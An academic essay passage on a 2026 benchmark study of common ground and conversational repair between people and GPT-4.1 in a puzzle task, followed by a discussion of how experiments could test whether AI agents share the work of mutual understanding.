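Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested repair by having forty people each work with GPT-4.1 on a practice puzzle and four others, using typed messages. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had to build it from the helper's descriptions, choosing from 24 pieces, many of which were similar. The person and GPT-4.1 were each the helper in half the sessions. In half of the sessions, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

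Poelitz and colleagues did not have pairs of people do the same puzzles. They compared their results with what earlier studies of human pairs had led them to expect:

| | Human pairs in earlier studies | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the helper can't see the work | Lower | Lower |
| Amount of talk when the helper can't see the work | Higher | About the same |
| Clarification and repair when the helper can't see the work | More | Less |
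| Change over repeated rounds | Better coordination, with less need for repair | No improvement in puzzles solved |

When people lose sight of each other's work, they usually check more by talking. The third row shows that participants working with GPT-4.1 checked less, although they were making more mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people gave up asking because the model did not build on their questions.

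One exchange shows how this could happen. GPT-4.1, as the helper, told a participant to put a beige piece with a diamond pattern in the top right corner. The participant asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress, then gave the instruction for the next piece. The first part of the reply was true and could have led to a repair. A human helper who couldn't see the pieces either might have asked the participant to describe the piece, or described the finished corner so the participant could check it. Instead, the participant had to continue without knowing whether the beige piece was correct.

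In another session, the participant, as the helper, told the model to rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees. When the same piece came up in the next puzzle, the model placed it without the rotation, and the participant had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues count this as forgetting a repair. This example is less convincing than the other because the patterns changed between puzzles, so a careful worker might not have assumed that the rotation still applied, though they could have asked.

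People also adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. It kept using full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people soon wrote "the checkerboard". It also introduced numbers for the pieces, which its software needed to move them, and some participants adopted these and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". In the model of Hawkins and colleagues, both partners revise what they expect words to mean to the other, but here the people did most of the revising.

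These results call for caution because each combination of role and view had only ten participants, and another language model, GPT-5.2, sorted the messages into clarifications, repairs and other acts. The earlier human pairs often spoke aloud, and typing may itself discourage people from checking. A comparison with human pairs on the same website would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

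GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and companies have since released much more capable models. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1 and expect later models to behave differently. They also cite work from 2025 in which researchers adapted models to use more of the interaction patterns that build common ground, and the models then collaborated better with people. So part of the problem may be how developers trained the models. Training that rewards each answer separately does little to encourage a question whose benefit appears three turns later.

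### Who does the work of understanding?

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder, the owner says "not that one", and the agent restores it and asks which folder she meant. One could say the agent took part in mutual understanding, because it responded to her objection and both of them now treat the same folder as the one to clear. But one could also say the owner did all the interpreting, because she noticed the mistake, found words the software would respond to and decided that its next action was good enough.

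Ethnomethodologists might question the choice itself. Many of the studies that Mlynář and colleagues reviewed describe people treating the same machine as a partner at one moment and as an object the next. When trouble arose, users sometimes stopped talking to the machine and started talking about it, often with a researcher in the room. One woman who lived with a health-coaching robot for ten days sometimes ended their talks by explaining that she had to go, but increasingly she just walked away. These observable changes suggest that people grant and withdraw the status of participant as they go along.

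Being treated as a participant doesn't show what a machine contributes. Telemarketers treat Lenny as a full participant, though Lenny contributes only recordings. The students in the counsellor experiment made the same mistake about a person who was reading out random answers. An experiment therefore has to vary what the machine does and measure whether the outcome changes.

The puzzle task would suit such an experiment because success does not depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers could replace some of the model's answers to requests for clarification with answers from other sessions. If people solved just as many puzzles, the model's answers would have contributed nothing, and people would have been doing the interpreting themselves. If they solved fewer, the model's original answers must have helped by addressing the particular trouble. Lenny would fail this test because its recordings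 don't respond to what the caller has said.

It also matters who notices the trouble. If an agent responds only to explicit complaints, the owner has to notice every misunderstanding herself. Researchers could test whether an agent does more by having the owner misread its report, as with the "archived" photographs, and recording whether it corrects her before she wipes the disk. An agent that often caught such misunderstandings, without raising false alarms about clear remarks, would be doing something that people do for each other.

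Corrections should also carry over to new cases. Suppose the owner says that "temp" isn't temporary because her holiday photographs are in it. A week later the agent finds a folder named "old stuff" containing scans of her grandmother's letters. If it protects only folders named "temp", it has stored her correction as an exception for that name. If it leaves the letters alone or asks about them, it has made some use of her reason. To test for this, researchers would have to invent cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data, because a model may already have learned from other people's complaints that family letters are precious.

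Pairs of people should take all these tests too, because people also let misunderstandings pass, forget corrections and leave the checking to whoever cares more about the result. If a human office assistant would also have deleted the letters, the agent's failure to protect them is not evidence that it lacks an understanding that people have.

A sceptic could accept good results on every test and still deny that the agent understands, perhaps because it has nothing to lose or cannot answer for its mistakes. Good results would not refute this objection, which is about what else understanding requires, but they would count against the narrower claim that people do all the interpretive work. GPT-4.1's results give that claim some support when the model could not see the puzzle, but less when it could, because it then used the pictures to find mistakes and tell the worker how to correct them.
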